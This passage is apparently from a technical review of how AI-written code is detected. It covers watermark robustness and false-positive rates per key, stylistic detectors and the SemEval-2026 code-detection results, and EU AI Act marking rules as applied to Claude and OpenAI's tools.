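Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee model human edits in the same way, as tokens unrelated to the key. They found that textGrain is more sensitive to this dilution than Gumbel-max when the text is predictable. If the most likely choice always has a probability of 90% in a text of 10,000 tokens, then, ignoring constant factors, about one token in ten must keep its mark for textGrain to remain detectable, but only about one in thirty for Gumbel-max with the best possible detector. In text where the model has plenty of choice, the limit is about one in a hundred for both.

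A detector could avoid some of the dilution by scoring each function, or each recorded file change, separately. But a short piece contains few free choices that could carry a mark. Testing many pieces also increases the chance of a false alarm. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 100 unmarked pieces produce one on average.

### Harmless choices are the easiest to edit

A watermark that must not break a program can only use choices that don't affect what the program does. Formatters, refactoring tools and colleagues who tidy up names almost always change only these choices, because their edits must also keep the program working. Routine editing can therefore remove the mark. A mark that relies on choices affecting the program's behavior might last longer, but it would also be more likely to cause a fault.

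Edits also affect some harmless choices more than others. An unusual name or construct is strong evidence of a watermark, but a maintainer is likely to correct it first. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, RoCoMark changed the parameter `arr` to `ENDPOINTS`, wrote out a `+=` in full and turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop. A language model then rewrote the function and happened to restore both `arr` and `+=`. The four-bit message survived and the `while` loop remained, but many Python programmers would have changed that back to a `for` loop too.

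Another option is to put the mark where most edits don't reach. *Blind Watermarking of Software Repositories via Module Placement* (2026) presents PlaceMark, which hides a 64-bit payload in the locations of a project's modules. In tests on three large Python projects, Django, Salt and Pylint, edits inside the files changed none of the bits, even when they renamed every local variable. The tests didn't cover renaming files or top-level functions. Developers also move modules when they reorganise a project, and moving a module is riskier than renaming a local variable because other files have to import it from its new location.

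Redundancy helps too, but it can cause false alarms. MATRIX survives many edits because its detector accepts a match in either names or constructs. With that rule, it flagged 5 of the 164 unmarked HumanEval programs GPT-4 had written (about 3%), but it flagged none when Nie and colleagues required both to match. Short messages can also cause false alarms. With four bits, RoCoMark's detector has a one-in-16 risk of a chance match, the same as RoSeMary's. Longer messages would make such matches rarer, but RoCoMark read 97% of the bits correctly when it hid four and only 91% when it hid eight.

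### One key for everybody's code

Designers usually calculate a token watermark's false-positive rate by treating the key as random. They show that, for a given human-written file, a randomly drawn key will match with a probability of at most, say, 1%. A company, however, draws one key and then checks a huge number of files with it.

The false-alarm rate averaged over all keys can differ from the rate for a single key. In an example from Dao and colleagues, 90% of keys never flag human text, and the remaining 10% each flag a tenth of it. The average is 1%, as advertised, but a company that drew one of the bad keys would wrongly flag 10% of what people write.

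To find out how often this happens, they drew 1,000 keys for each of several text watermarks. They tested every key on 10,000 unmarked samples from each dataset, with the threshold set for an advertised false-alarm rate of 1%. The datasets included web pages, emails, legal texts and Python files from GitHub, and each sample was the first 1,000 tokens of a document. They called a key bad if it flagged more than 1.5% of a dataset. With 10,000 samples, a key with a true rate of 1% would exceed that by chance less than once in a thousand.

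On Python, the guarantee held on average, with a false-alarm rate below 1% for both methods, but it failed for 7.5% of the green-list keys and 11% of the Gumbel-max keys.

The cause is that files resemble each other. In Python, a full stop almost always follows `self`. If the key makes the full stop green after `self`, nearly every file that defines a class gains a green token. The detector in these tests counted each distinct pair only once per file, but Python has many such common pairs, and a key that happens to make a lot of them green adds green tokens to almost every file. This effect would average out over many keys, but the company has just one. A larger sample of files doesn't help, because the same pairs appear in all of them.

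Longer contexts help with ordinary prose, where few sequences of several words appear in a large share of documents. When Dao and colleagues increased the context of a simplified green list from one token to four, the share of bad keys fell from 11.8% to zero on web pages, but only from 8.1% to 1.6% on code. Programs repeat much longer sequences, such as licence headers and standard templates, and a key can do well or badly on those by chance too. A four-token context also makes the watermark easier to lose through editing, as in the `total` example, so a provider can't reduce both kinds of error just by changing the context length.

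Suresh and colleagues' older results may show the same effect. Their threshold should have produced a false alarm about once in 700 samples, but they measured rates of up to 6%. The rates were highest in tests that added several lines of the same form, where the detector could count one unlucky pair of tokens repeatedly. But with only 164 problems in groups of three, 6% amounts to only a handful of false alarms.

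### A threshold set on web pages

A provider can also measure the false-positive rate instead of calculating it. It scores a large sample of unmarked text with its own key and sets the threshold so that only 1% of the sample exceeds it. This procedure, called calibration, takes account of the particular key. But it only works if the text that people later check resembles the sample. (Stylistic detectors have the same weakness.)

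Google's SynthID-Text can use either of two detectors. The simple one averages the key's values over the tokens, and theory gives its approximate false-positive rate. The other, a Bayesian detector, learns from examples how to score a text. No formula gives its false-positive rate, so its threshold can only be set by calibration.

Dao and colleagues calibrated every key on 10,000 web pages from the C4 collection. The Bayesian detector flagged 1.12% of other C4 pages, close to the advertised false-alarm rate. It flagged an average of 34.12% of the Python code, and all 1,000 keys were bad. When the advertised rate was 5%, it flagged 70% of the Python code.

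The next table gives the results on Python at an advertised rate of 1%.

| Detector | Average rate, threshold from theory | Bad keys | Average rate, calibrated on web pages | Bad keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain green list | 0.85% | 7.5% | 1.13% | 23.8% |
| Gumbel-max | 0.90% | 11.0% | 1.15% | 23.8% |
| SynthID, simple average | 0.97% | 3.8% | 0.99% | 5.1% |
| textGrain, reimplemented | 1.00% | 4.4% | 1.00% | 4.6% |
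| SynthID, Bayesian | – | – | 34.12% | 100% |

Calibration on web pages more than doubled the share of bad keys on code for the green list and Gumbel-max. It corrected each key for phrases common in web prose, which are largely unrelated to those common in Python, so the correction was close to random for code and often made the keys worse.

The two SynthID detectors use the same kind of mark, so the false alarms come from the Bayesian scoring and its calibration. A provider could avoid most of them by switching to the simple detector, without changing how the model generates text. The simple detector would miss slightly more long marked texts. It caught 97.8% of marked passages of 1,000 tokens, while the Bayesian one caught practically all of them.

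The Bayesian detector's errors also varied widely among kinds of prose. It flagged 0.4% of Wikipedia articles and about 21% of legal documents. When Dao and colleagues calibrated detectors on web text from one year and tested them on later years, the Bayesian detector deteriorated fastest. Calibrating it on code would probably help, but a threshold that suits Python files from GitHub might not suit student exercises or database queries.

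None of these figures measures a company's own detector, because those detectors aren't public. Dao and colleagues rebuilt textGrain from OpenAI's technical report. They suspect Google uses a version of the Bayesian detector but couldn't confirm it. Anthropic's detector for Claude may calculate scores or set thresholds differently. OpenAI has published its own detection figures, but outsiders can't yet run its detector on human code to check for false alarms.

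### A stricter threshold and what it costs

For detectors with a theoretical false-positive rate, Dao and colleagues recommend setting that rate to $\alpha^2/4$ if the target is $\alpha$. For a target of 1%, that is 0.0025%, or one false alarm in 40,000 files averaged over keys.

The reason is that the average false-positive rate across keys is at most 0.0025%. Call a key bad if its false-positive rate is above 0.5%. At most 0.5% of keys can be bad, because if more were, they alone would push the average above 0.5% × 0.5%, or 0.0025%. The chance of drawing a bad key, plus the chance that a good key flags a particular file, is therefore at most 1%. This argument assumes nothing about what the files contain, so it applies to both code and prose. In the experiments, no key of any detector that used this threshold was bad on any dataset.

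On marked prose of 1,000 tokens, detection rates fell only slightly for most detectors. The rate fell from 99.8% to 99.3% with the green list and stayed at 99.9% with the reimplemented textGrain. It fell more with the simple SynthID detector, from 97.8% to 93.4%. Detection rates dropped further on shorter passages.

Detection is even harder for code. The 1% threshold requires a $z$ of about 2.3, and the stricter one requires about 4.1, close to the 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues originally used. Under the earlier assumptions, a detector that scores only free tokens reaches these values on average after about 170 and 510 tokens of code. A watermarked function of 200 tokens would therefore usually pass the first threshold but not the second.

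The remedy doesn't work for the Bayesian detector, which has no theoretical rate to start from. Calibrating a threshold of 0.0025% would require at least 40,000 texts for each key, and those texts would have to resemble the files people later check.

### Three hundred submissions

A teacher needs both an accurate false-positive rate and the number of submissions that carry a mark to judge how likely a flagged student is to have used AI. If 300 students each submit a program, 30 of the programs are marked, and the detector catches half of those, it flags 15 programs correctly.

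If 30 of 300 programs are marked and a detector catches half of them, it misses 15. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 3 of the 270 unmarked programs, so roughly five flags in six are correct. At a rate of 33%, close to the Bayesian detector's average on Python, it flags about 89 unmarked programs, and only 15 of its 104 flags, or about one in seven, are correct.

More generally, if a share $s$ of the programs is marked, and the true-positive and false-positive rates are $t$ and $f$, the share of correct flags is

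$$\frac{s\,t}{s\,t + (1-s)\,f}.$$

If only 3 of the 300 programs were marked, even the 1% detector would produce about 3 false flags for every 1.5 correct ones.

These are averages, and a single class could differ greatly from them. Students often build on the same starter code, so their files share many token sequences. With a fixed key, those sequences raise or lower all the scores together, so one key might falsely flag nobody and another might falsely flag dozens of students. If the teacher had a watermarked model write the starter code, every submission could carry a genuine watermark that isn't evidence that the student used AI. Scoring only the lines each student added would reduce both problems but leave the detector less code to analyze.

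## Recognising AI-written code by its style

Many models add no watermark to their code, so a teacher who suspects that one of them wrote a program has only the code to examine. Stylistic detectors score how closely a program's style resembles that of AI-written code. Their developers train or tune them on samples of human and AI code.

### Counting spaces, comments and names

The simplest detectors describe a program by a list of measurements. *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues, 2026) uses three groups of measurements. The first covers size and layout, such as line length, indentation and the share of lines that are blank or contain comments. The second covers names, including their length and whether they use snake_case or camelCase. The third covers structure, such as the number of loops and the cyclomatic complexity, which is one plus the number of points where the program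 can branch.

The earlier function `count_even` has six lines, no comments, an average indentation of 5.3 spaces and a complexity of 3, because it has one loop and one condition. If the body were a single `return` line, the average indentation would be 2. The same person or model could have written either version, so one measurement of a short function is weak evidence, and a detector has to combine many measurements.

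Nirob and colleagues trained several classifiers on 500,000 programs, mostly in Python. The best was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees. It reached an AUROC of 0.995 on 100,000 other programs. The most useful measurements were indentation, the share of blank lines and the depth of the syntax tree.

A trained code encoder replaces the hand-picked list. CodeBERT, for instance, is a neural network that learned from code in six programming languages and turns each program into 768 numbers. A simple classifier using these numbers did almost as well as the random forest, with an AUROC of 0.994. But such a result is much harder to explain to an accused student, because none of the numbers has an obvious meaning.

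GPTSniffer, one of the early detectors for ChatGPT's code, was also based on CodeBERT. Chauhan and Nur (2026) write in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* that it worked well on ChatGPT's code but generalised poorly to other models. They also cite a 2024 study by Pan and colleagues, in which general-purpose detectors of AI text did little better than chance on code.

### Predictability and DetectCodeGPT

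Many detectors for prose run a language model over a text and measure how well it predicts each token, on the assumption that machine-written text is easier to predict. The signal is weaker in code because a programming language's grammar makes many tokens predictable whoever wrote them.

DetectCodeGPT, which Shi and colleagues presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2025, alters code slightly and measures how its predictability changes. Similar detectors for prose blank out phrases and have a second model fill them in. Doing this to a program could easily turn it into nonsense, so DetectCodeGPT inserts extra spaces and line breaks instead. Its developers had noticed that AI-written code is especially regular in its spacing and line breaks.

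The procedure starts by measuring how surprising the original program is to a language model. The software then makes several copies with random extra whitespace and measures each of them in the same way. If $L(x)$ is the average surprise per token of a program $x$, and $\tilde x_1, \dots, \tilde x_k$ are the altered copies, the score in simplified form is

$$D = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} L(\tilde x_i) - L(x).$$

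Suppose a model always puts one space on each side of an equals sign and one blank line between functions. Its program might have a surprise of 0.6 (the numbers here are invented), and the altered copies 0.95, because each extra space breaks a regular pattern. A person who mixes `total=0` with `count = 1` might start at 0.8 and also end at 0.95. The detector would flag the model's program because its surprise rises by 0.35, compared with 0.15 for the person's. A formatter such as Black would remove much of this difference by making the person's spacing as regular as the model's.

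In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that DetectCodeGPT and five other likelihood methods did no better than chance on files from current models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. (This is not the Xu who led the work on CodeMark-LLM.) DetectCodeGPT had an average AUROC of 0.518 and caught 0.4% of the AI files at a 1% false-positive rate.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that machine code is more predictable than human code, which did not hold for their files. Their models had written code from a description of each human file, without seeing the file. DetectCodeGPT did somewhat better on two public collections containing other kinds of samples, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.67, but it caught only 3% to 7% of the AI code at that false-positive rate.

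### A competition with unfamiliar test code

The near-perfect scores in *Whitespaces Don't Lie* come from training and test programs in the same collection. SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language technology, tested a harder case in 2026. The call for entries, ACL's *SemEval-2026 Task 13*, gave academic integrity, hiring and software security as reasons for the competition. (ACL is the Association for Computational Linguistics.)

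In the main subtask, teams built detectors to tell whether a person or a model wrote a piece of code. They received 500,000 labelled training samples, all solutions to algorithmic problems, with 91.5% in Python and the rest in C++ and Java. The 500,000 test samples also included Go, PHP, C#, C and JavaScript, as well as research and production code.

The organisers ranked teams by macro F1. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with the true-positive rate:

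$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{true-positive rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{true-positive rate}}.$$

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for AI code and human code, so a detector can't score well by giving everything the more common label.

In SemEval-2026 Task 13, random guessing scores about 0.5, and the organisers' baseline, a version of CodeBERT, scored 0.305. Ispas and Nisioi (2026, *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*) came sixth of 81 teams with 0.737, and Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026, *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*) came tenth with 0.698. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026, *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*) scored 0.730 with their official entry and 0.789 with a larger model.

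Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, compared encoders with a few simple measurements. The next table shows macro F1 on validation samples, which resembled the training data, and on test samples. Yotkova and colleagues tested GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT, on only 1,000 of the test samples.

| Detector | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
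| GraphCodeBERT (Yotkova and colleagues) | 0.982 | 0.251 |
| Comments and parsing errors (Yotkova and colleagues) | 0.648 | 0.639 |
| Qwen3-8B (Berdichevsky and colleagues) | 0.991 | 0.450 |
| Qwen3-32B, official entry (Berdichevsky and colleagues) | 0.989 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Berdichevsky and colleagues) | 0.996 | 0.789 |
| UniXcoder (Chauhan and Nur) | 0.993 | 0.845 |

A validation score of 0.99 is evidently almost no guide to how a detector will do on unfamiliar code. The simple detector's score hardly fell, but it was lower to begin with. That detector used the share of lines that are comments, the share of verbs among the words in comments (two of the six words in "calculate the total and return it", for example), and the share of parsing errors that fall near the end of the code, where a model's answer may break off.

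Chauhan and Nur's 0.845 is hard to compare with the other results. Their precision and recall imply that about half of their test samples were AI-written. In *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026) report a precision of 22.1% and a true-positive rate of 87.9% for their CodeBERT detector on unseen languages and domains. Both figures can be correct only if at most 24% of their samples were AI-written. The two teams apparently tested on different proportions of AI-written code.

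### Why the scores fell

A useful clue in one language can mislead in another. Ispas and Nisioi report that AI code averaged 1,053 characters and human code 600 across the training set, which was mostly Python. In the C++ and Java samples, however, the human code was longer. A detector that learned from Python to associate longer code with AI would tend to misclassify C++ code.

Unfamiliar languages don't explain all of the errors. Ispas and Nisioi's CodeBERT detector misjudged 20% of the JavaScript samples and 19% of those in C, but also 14% of those in C++ and Java, languages it had seen in training. The change from competition problems to research and production code probably accounts for some of these errors. Some test samples also mixed code with ordinary text, unlike the training data.

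The threshold also mattered a great deal. Skurla and colleagues' detector scored 0.480 when it flagged every sample it rated more likely AI than human, and 0.698 when it flagged only samples with a reported probability of 100%. The reported probabilities were far too high on this code. Subhiksha and colleagues had the same problem, since nearly four in five of their flags were wrong.

Careful training improves a detector's performance. The organisers' baseline and Ispas and Nisioi's entry both used CodeBERT, but the baseline scored 0.305 and the entry scored 0.737. Ispas and Nisioi trained on equal amounts of code in each language, randomly deleted comments and file headers so the detector couldn't depend on them, and set the threshold partly on difficult samples. They didn't test these steps separately, so it isn't clear which one improved the score most.

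The collection also contained signs of AI authorship that have little to do with how models program. Yotkova and colleagues found about 5,000 training samples with the language's name, such as `python`, alone on a line. They suggest that the models were imitating Markdown, the markup in which chatbots usually present code. Labelling only these samples as AI-written raised macro F1 by 0.05 compared with labelling every sample human. Someone who copies only the code from a chat window would not include that line.

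Orel, Azizov and colleagues tested detectors on a similar range of languages and domains in *AICD Bench* and judged their performance "far below practical usability". That seems right for a detector downloaded and applied to a new kind of code, but less clearly so for one whose developers have chosen the training samples and threshold for a particular use.

### Comparing two predictions of the same token

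*From Tokens to Files*, published in October 2026, gives the strongest evidence so far that a stylistic detector can have few false alarms on real code. Xu and colleagues took a small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and trained two add-ons for it. One learned to predict AI-written files and the other human-written files. For every token $x_t$, the detector calculates

$$s_t = \log p_{\text{AI}}(x_t) - \log p_{\text{human}}(x_t),$$

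where each probability takes the preceding tokens into account. The file's score is the average over all tokens.

If the AI version gives the name `result` a probability of 40% and the human version gives it 10%, the token scores $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$. After `for n`, both versions give `in` about 99%, so its score is practically zero. The simpler likelihood methods fail because of the effect of grammar, and subtracting the human version's log-probability removes that effect. The AI version's predictions alone had an AUROC of 0.522, while the difference had an average AUROC of 0.838.

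The evidence in a single token is usually tiny, but it adds up over a long file. A file counts as suspicious if its average score exceeds 0.0116. At that threshold, the AI version gives a typical token a probability only about 1% higher than the human version does.

To make the AI files, one model summarised a human file from a public repository and another wrote a new file from the summary alone. This gave the human and AI files the same tasks, so a detector couldn't use the task to tell them apart. Other tests used code from models that had not contributed to the training data, or files that contained both human and AI code.

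The next table shows AUROCs for a classifier that used only whitespace, for the full detector, and for the full detector after Xu and colleagues erased the code's formatting. They removed all indentation and blank lines and reduced every other run of spaces to a single space. The last column gives the share of AI-written files that the full detector caught at a 1% false-positive rate, calculated from its F1 scores.

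| What the model did | Whitespace only | Full detector | Formatting erased | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a file from a summary | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.925 | 79% |
| The same, with four unfamiliar models | 0.643 | 0.968 | 0.941 | 80% |
| Read the human file and wrote its own version | 0.666 | 0.972 | 0.914 | 74% |
| Completed a file that a person had begun | 0.539 | 0.711 | 0.675 | 12% |
| Refactored a human file | 0.600 | 0.810 | 0.741 | 31% |
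| Filled gaps in a human file | 0.504 | 0.601 | 0.619 | 6% |
| Average | 0.600 | 0.838 | 0.802 | 47% |

Whitespace alone gave an average AUROC of 0.60, and erasing all formatting lowered the detector's score by only about 3.5 points, so a formatter would not defeat it. These results seem to contradict *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, where indentation was among the best clues. The human and AI programs in that paper's collection probably came from different kinds of sources with different layout habits. Most of that difference disappears when the human and AI programs cover the same tasks.

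Comments are a bigger weakness. When Xu and colleagues left them out of the score, the AUROC fell to 0.802, and the average share of AI files caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 47% to 21%. Someone who deletes the comments or asks the model not to write any would escape detection much more often.

### Nearly twenty thousand old files

To measure false alarms, Xu and colleagues ran the detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022. They kept the threshold they had set on other human-written files, where it produced 1% false alarms. The full detector flagged 0.60% of the files, or about 117. Three variants that score blocks or lines before judging the whole file flagged between 0.55% and 0.81%.

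This is a strong test, partly because few programmers had an AI model to help them before 2022, so it doesn't rely on anyone's word about who wrote the code. Some files may be newer than their repositories, but any AI code the detector flagged in them would count as a false alarm and make the detector look worse than it is. The files also came from real projects in many languages, and the threshold had been fixed in advance. With so many files, the margin of sampling error would be only about 0.1 percentage points if the files were independent, but files from the same project resemble each other, so the real margin is somewhat wider.

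False alarm rates varied widely between languages. The full detector flagged 0.28% of Java files but 1.42% of PHP files. One of the variants flagged 0.55% of all files but 4.31% of Dart files. There were only 255 Dart files, so this amounts to 11 false alarms, but the difference is still a reason to question using a single threshold for every language.

Beginners are the most important group that this test leaves out. Public repositories contain mostly the work of people confident enough to publish it, while first-year students write short exercises that follow their teacher's examples. These exercises also contain far fewer tokens, so small differences could add up less. Chauhan and Nur's detector flagged a human-written, two-line function that returned the first half of a sorted list as AI-written, apparently because it was concise and had no comments. The detector flagged 24% of the human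 samples in their test, although they hadn't chosen its threshold to keep false alarms low.

The old files also can't show how the detector would classify code that people write today. People who learned to program with a model's help may have adopted its way of naming things and writing comments. Many programmers also read AI code every day at work and may come to write like it. If human style moves towards that of models, a threshold that suited code from 2021 will produce more false alarms.

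### Files with two authors

Much code is now written partly by people and partly by AI, and the table shows that the detector often misses the AI's part. It caught 79% of the files that a model had written from a summary, but only 12% of those a model had completed and 6% of those in which it had filled gaps. Human code around the AI lines dilutes the average score, just as it dilutes a watermark. A model that continues somebody's file also tends to adopt its names and layout, so the AI lines look less like AI.

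Scoring smaller pieces helps somewhat when the AI part is long. On completed files, a variant that scored blocks of eight lines did clearly better than averaging over the whole file. But the scores for individual blocks and lines are unreliable by themselves. On the old repository files, the detector wrongly flagged 9.9% of eight-line blocks and 17.3% of single lines, so a tool that highlights suspicious lines would mark about one line in six of an entirely human file.

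Very short AI passages are even harder to detect. Xu and colleagues also tested the detector on HybridCodeAuthorship, a collection of files labelled line by line, where a typical AI passage is two lines long. The AUROC for single lines was 0.589, not far above chance.

One subtask of the SemEval competition was to label code as human, AI, a mixture of both, or AI code that imitates a person. Skurla and colleagues came fifth of 32 with a macro F1 of 0.686. On a related collection, their detector did worst on mixed code, which it often mistook for pure AI code. That mistake matters to a university that allows autocomplete but forbids generating whole solutions, though it is harmless for some other purposes.

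### Estimating how much code AI wrote

The same detectors can be used to estimate the AI-written share of public repositories. Such an estimate doesn't require a correct verdict on any particular file, only accurate error rates. Suppose a detector flags a share $q$ of all files, and has a true-positive rate $t$ and a false-positive rate $f$. The share $s$ of files with AI code is then

$$s = \frac{q-f}{t-f}.$$

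Researchers can measure a detector's false-positive rate on old code, as Xu and colleagues did. The true-positive rate is much harder to establish because it depends on how programmers use models.

If the detector has a false-positive rate of 1% and flags 5% of the files in a collection, the share of files that contain AI code depends on how the models were used. If they wrote whole files from descriptions, the true-positive rate is about 79%, and the share is $(5-1)/(79-1)$, or 5%. If they only completed files that people had started, the true-positive rate is 12% and the share is 36%. If they only filled gaps, the share is about 80%.

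With 10,000 files, the random sampling error in the flagged share is only about 0.4 percentage points. An estimate that reports just this error would look precise, even though a different assumption about how people use AI could change the answer sixteenfold. A useful margin of error has to include the uncertainty in both $t$ and $f$. It also helps to define what is being counted, since a file with one AI-written line counts as much here as a file written entirely by a model. The share of lines or functions written by AI would usually be much smaller than the share of files with any AI code.

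False positives distort estimates of AI use most when little of the code is AI-written. If a detector flags 1.2% of a collection and its false-positive rate is 0.6%, about half of the flags are false. If the false-positive rate for the languages in that collection is actually 1.2%, the collection may contain no AI code. Measuring the change from one year to the next avoids some of this uncertainty, because a constant error cancels out. But a gradual change in human style could look like growing use of AI.

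### Style compared with a watermark

A stylistic detector can examine code that has no watermark. Nobody can force open models to add one when people run them on their own computers, and plenty of AI code is older than the watermarks of 2026. A stylistic detector can also flag programs that a watermark happened to leave unchanged, which made up at least a quarter of the marked programs in Nemecek and colleagues' experiment.

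A watermark match points to one company's key, while style gives much weaker evidence of which model wrote the code. In the SemEval subtask on this question, detectors had to attribute code to a human or one of ten model families. Ispas and Nisioi came seventh of 34 with a macro F1 of 0.422. Kupfer, Hader and colleagues (2026) came fifth, and found that ModernBERT, a general-purpose encoder, did better than encoders trained specifically on code. Chauhan and Nur's first attempt labelled almost everything human. It was right 88.4% of the time because 88.4% of the samples were human, but its macro F1 was only 0.086.

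A watermark needs places where the model can choose between several tokens, while a stylistic detector needs models and people to make those choices differently on average. If a model gave every token exactly the probability it has in human code, $s_t$ would be zero everywhere and no stylistic detector could work. A watermark still could, because the key would influence which token the model picked.

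Models do not yet write like that, but the differences can change from one model to the next. Even so, Xu and colleagues' detectors recognised code from four unfamiliar models as easily as code from the models in their training data, although all the models were roughly contemporary and followed the same procedure. The detectors did much worse on DroidCollection, a public collection with other models, prompts and human sources. The best AUROC there for any detector that Xu and colleagues had trained on their own files was 0.725. After further training on samples from DroidCollection, their best detector reached 0.996 and caught 94% of the AI code at a 1% false-positive rate.

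Regular retraining can therefore keep a stylistic detector useful, as long as its developers can get suitable samples. They can easily generate new AI code, but it is harder to be sure that new code is human, since a file from a public repository in 2026 may have been written with a model's help. Developers could collect programs that people write under supervision, for example in exams, but these would be short and would not look much like production code. A watermark's designers also need human code to check for false alarms with a particular key, as Dao and colleagues' results show. However, they can still use old code for part of that check, and they don't have to update the detector to match each new model's style.

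## Watermarks in Claude and Codex, and the EU rules behind them

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini apps since 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI started watermarking in 2026, when the EU's AI Act began to require marks on AI-generated text. Both companies also watermark output from their coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. Researchers can run the open-source version of Google's watermark, SynthID-Text, on their own computers, but they can't run Anthropic's or OpenAI's, so most of the facts about those two come from the companies themselves.

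### What the AI Act requires

Article 50(2) of the Act covers AI systems that generate or alter images, audio, video or text. The provider, usually the company that offers the system under its own name, must mark the output in a form that software can read and make sure that people can detect the output as AI-generated. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a mark that nobody can check for is not enough.

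The duties also apply to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. Systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input are exempt. Systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

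The Act does not prescribe a method, but its preamble mentions watermarks, metadata, logs and fingerprints, among others. With logging, the provider would leave the output unchanged, keep a copy of each answer and compare suspicious texts with those copies. This would require storing a vast number of private conversations. A watermark does not require such an archive, and unlike metadata, it stays with text that is copied and pasted.

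The Commission also published a Code of Practice on 10 June 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports. About 190 organisations have voluntarily signed it, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The Commission accepts the Code's measures as a way to demonstrate compliance. A provider that uses another method must show that it is adequate, and authorities in different countries will assess it individually, so providers have a strong practical reason to sign.

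### Does code need a mark?

Sources disagree about whether the duty extends to source code. Nemecek and colleagues write that it does. The Act's wording allows that reading, since it covers "text" and has no exception for programs. The Commission defines text as characters that people can read and interpret, which would fit a Python file.

The guidelines of 20 July nevertheless exempt code. Point 68 lists source code among the content outside Article 50(2) and defines it as content in a programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language, meant for a computer to interpret, compile or execute. Database queries in SQL and configuration files in YAML or JSON are exempt too. The Commission reasons that the article should protect people from deception and manipulation, so it doesn't target content unrelated to that aim.

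These guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. But Faegre Drinker expects national authorities to use them as their main reference, so for now a provider can reasonably assume it doesn't have to mark code.

The exemption is less clear for the English text that comes with code. According to the guidelines, it "may" include comments that form an integral part of the program. The law firm William Fry concluded from the draft version that the exemption probably covers comments and docstrings, but not separate documentation or explanations. If a user asks for the function `count_even` and gets it with two paragraphs on how it works, the provider has to mark the paragraphs but not the function. The user will probably copy only the function into the project, so a provider that marked only what the law requires might leave nothing to detect in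 the finished code.

Both companies watermark code, although the exemption means they don't have to. Anthropic watermarks all text from supported models, including code, and Bonk (2026), in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, describes OpenAI's watermark as covering text and code. One possible reason is that a model's answer often switches between English and code. To leave the code unmarked, the software would have to detect each switch as it happened.

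### Claude

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text with a version of SynthID-Text. The company says the watermark changes only the source of the randomness, which fits SynthID-Text's distortion-free setting, but it hasn't said which setting it uses.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark applies worldwide and in all Anthropic's products, including Claude Code and the API, the interface that lets other companies' software use the model. It also covers Claude accessed through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Users can't turn it off. Anthropic says it marks text outside the EU too because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region.

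The company started with models released since 2 August 2026 and has been adding older ones. Its list now has 19 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. For six of the older models (Opus 4.6, 4.5 and 3, Sonnet 4.6 and 4.5, and Haiku 4.5), the text may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature, top-k or top-p setting from its default. Top-k limits the choice of each token to the k most likely, and top-p limits it to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. Developers who want predictable code often lower these settings, so some code from these six models is probably unmarked.

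In response to worries about code, Anthropic says it doesn't apply the watermark where only one output would be right, such as after "2 + 2 =", so code generally carries less of it than other text. The company expects the watermark to appear where the choice of output is arbitrary, such as in comments, and to have a negligible effect on the code itself.

This can't be literally true of every token that matters. The software that draws the tokens has only the model's probabilities, which don't show which tokens would break the program. Suppose the model gives `<` a 60% chance and `<=` a 40% chance in a loop condition where only `<` is correct. The watermark would act on this choice just as it would on a choice between two good variable names. If the watermark is distortion-free, though, the wrong symbol keeps its 40% chance on average.

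Anthropic may mean only that the key has almost no effect on the choice of token when one token is nearly certain, which is true of every distortion-free method. Or the software may turn the watermark off whenever the entropy falls below a cutoff, as SWEET does. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no company has disclosed whether it uses such a cutoff.

In internal tests, Anthropic saw no effect from watermarking on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. It gave no figures for these tests and no detection rate for prose or code. Its main published evidence comes from Google, which compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of watermarked and ordinary Gemini answers and found no significant difference across nearly 20 million responses. This is good evidence for everyday questions but weak evidence for code, because a user may approve of a function before it fails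 on an unusual input. Google also ran the comparison itself and published only the totals.

Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, and so can some companies that have to check marks in their own Claude output. Individual developers aren't on the list. A university could apply, but Anthropic warns that the signal is unreliable in very short passages, and many first-year programming exercises are very short.

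Anyone can use a free checker for the signed metadata that Claude attaches to supported files, such as PNG images. The checker doesn't help identify a function copied from a chat window.

### ChatGPT and Codex

OpenAI had built a text watermark years earlier and decided not to release it. Nemecek and colleagues recount two of the concerns OpenAI raised in 2024. Even a low false-positive rate would produce many wrong accusations at OpenAI's scale, and the burden would fall more heavily on groups such as non-native speakers, who rely more on AI for writing help.

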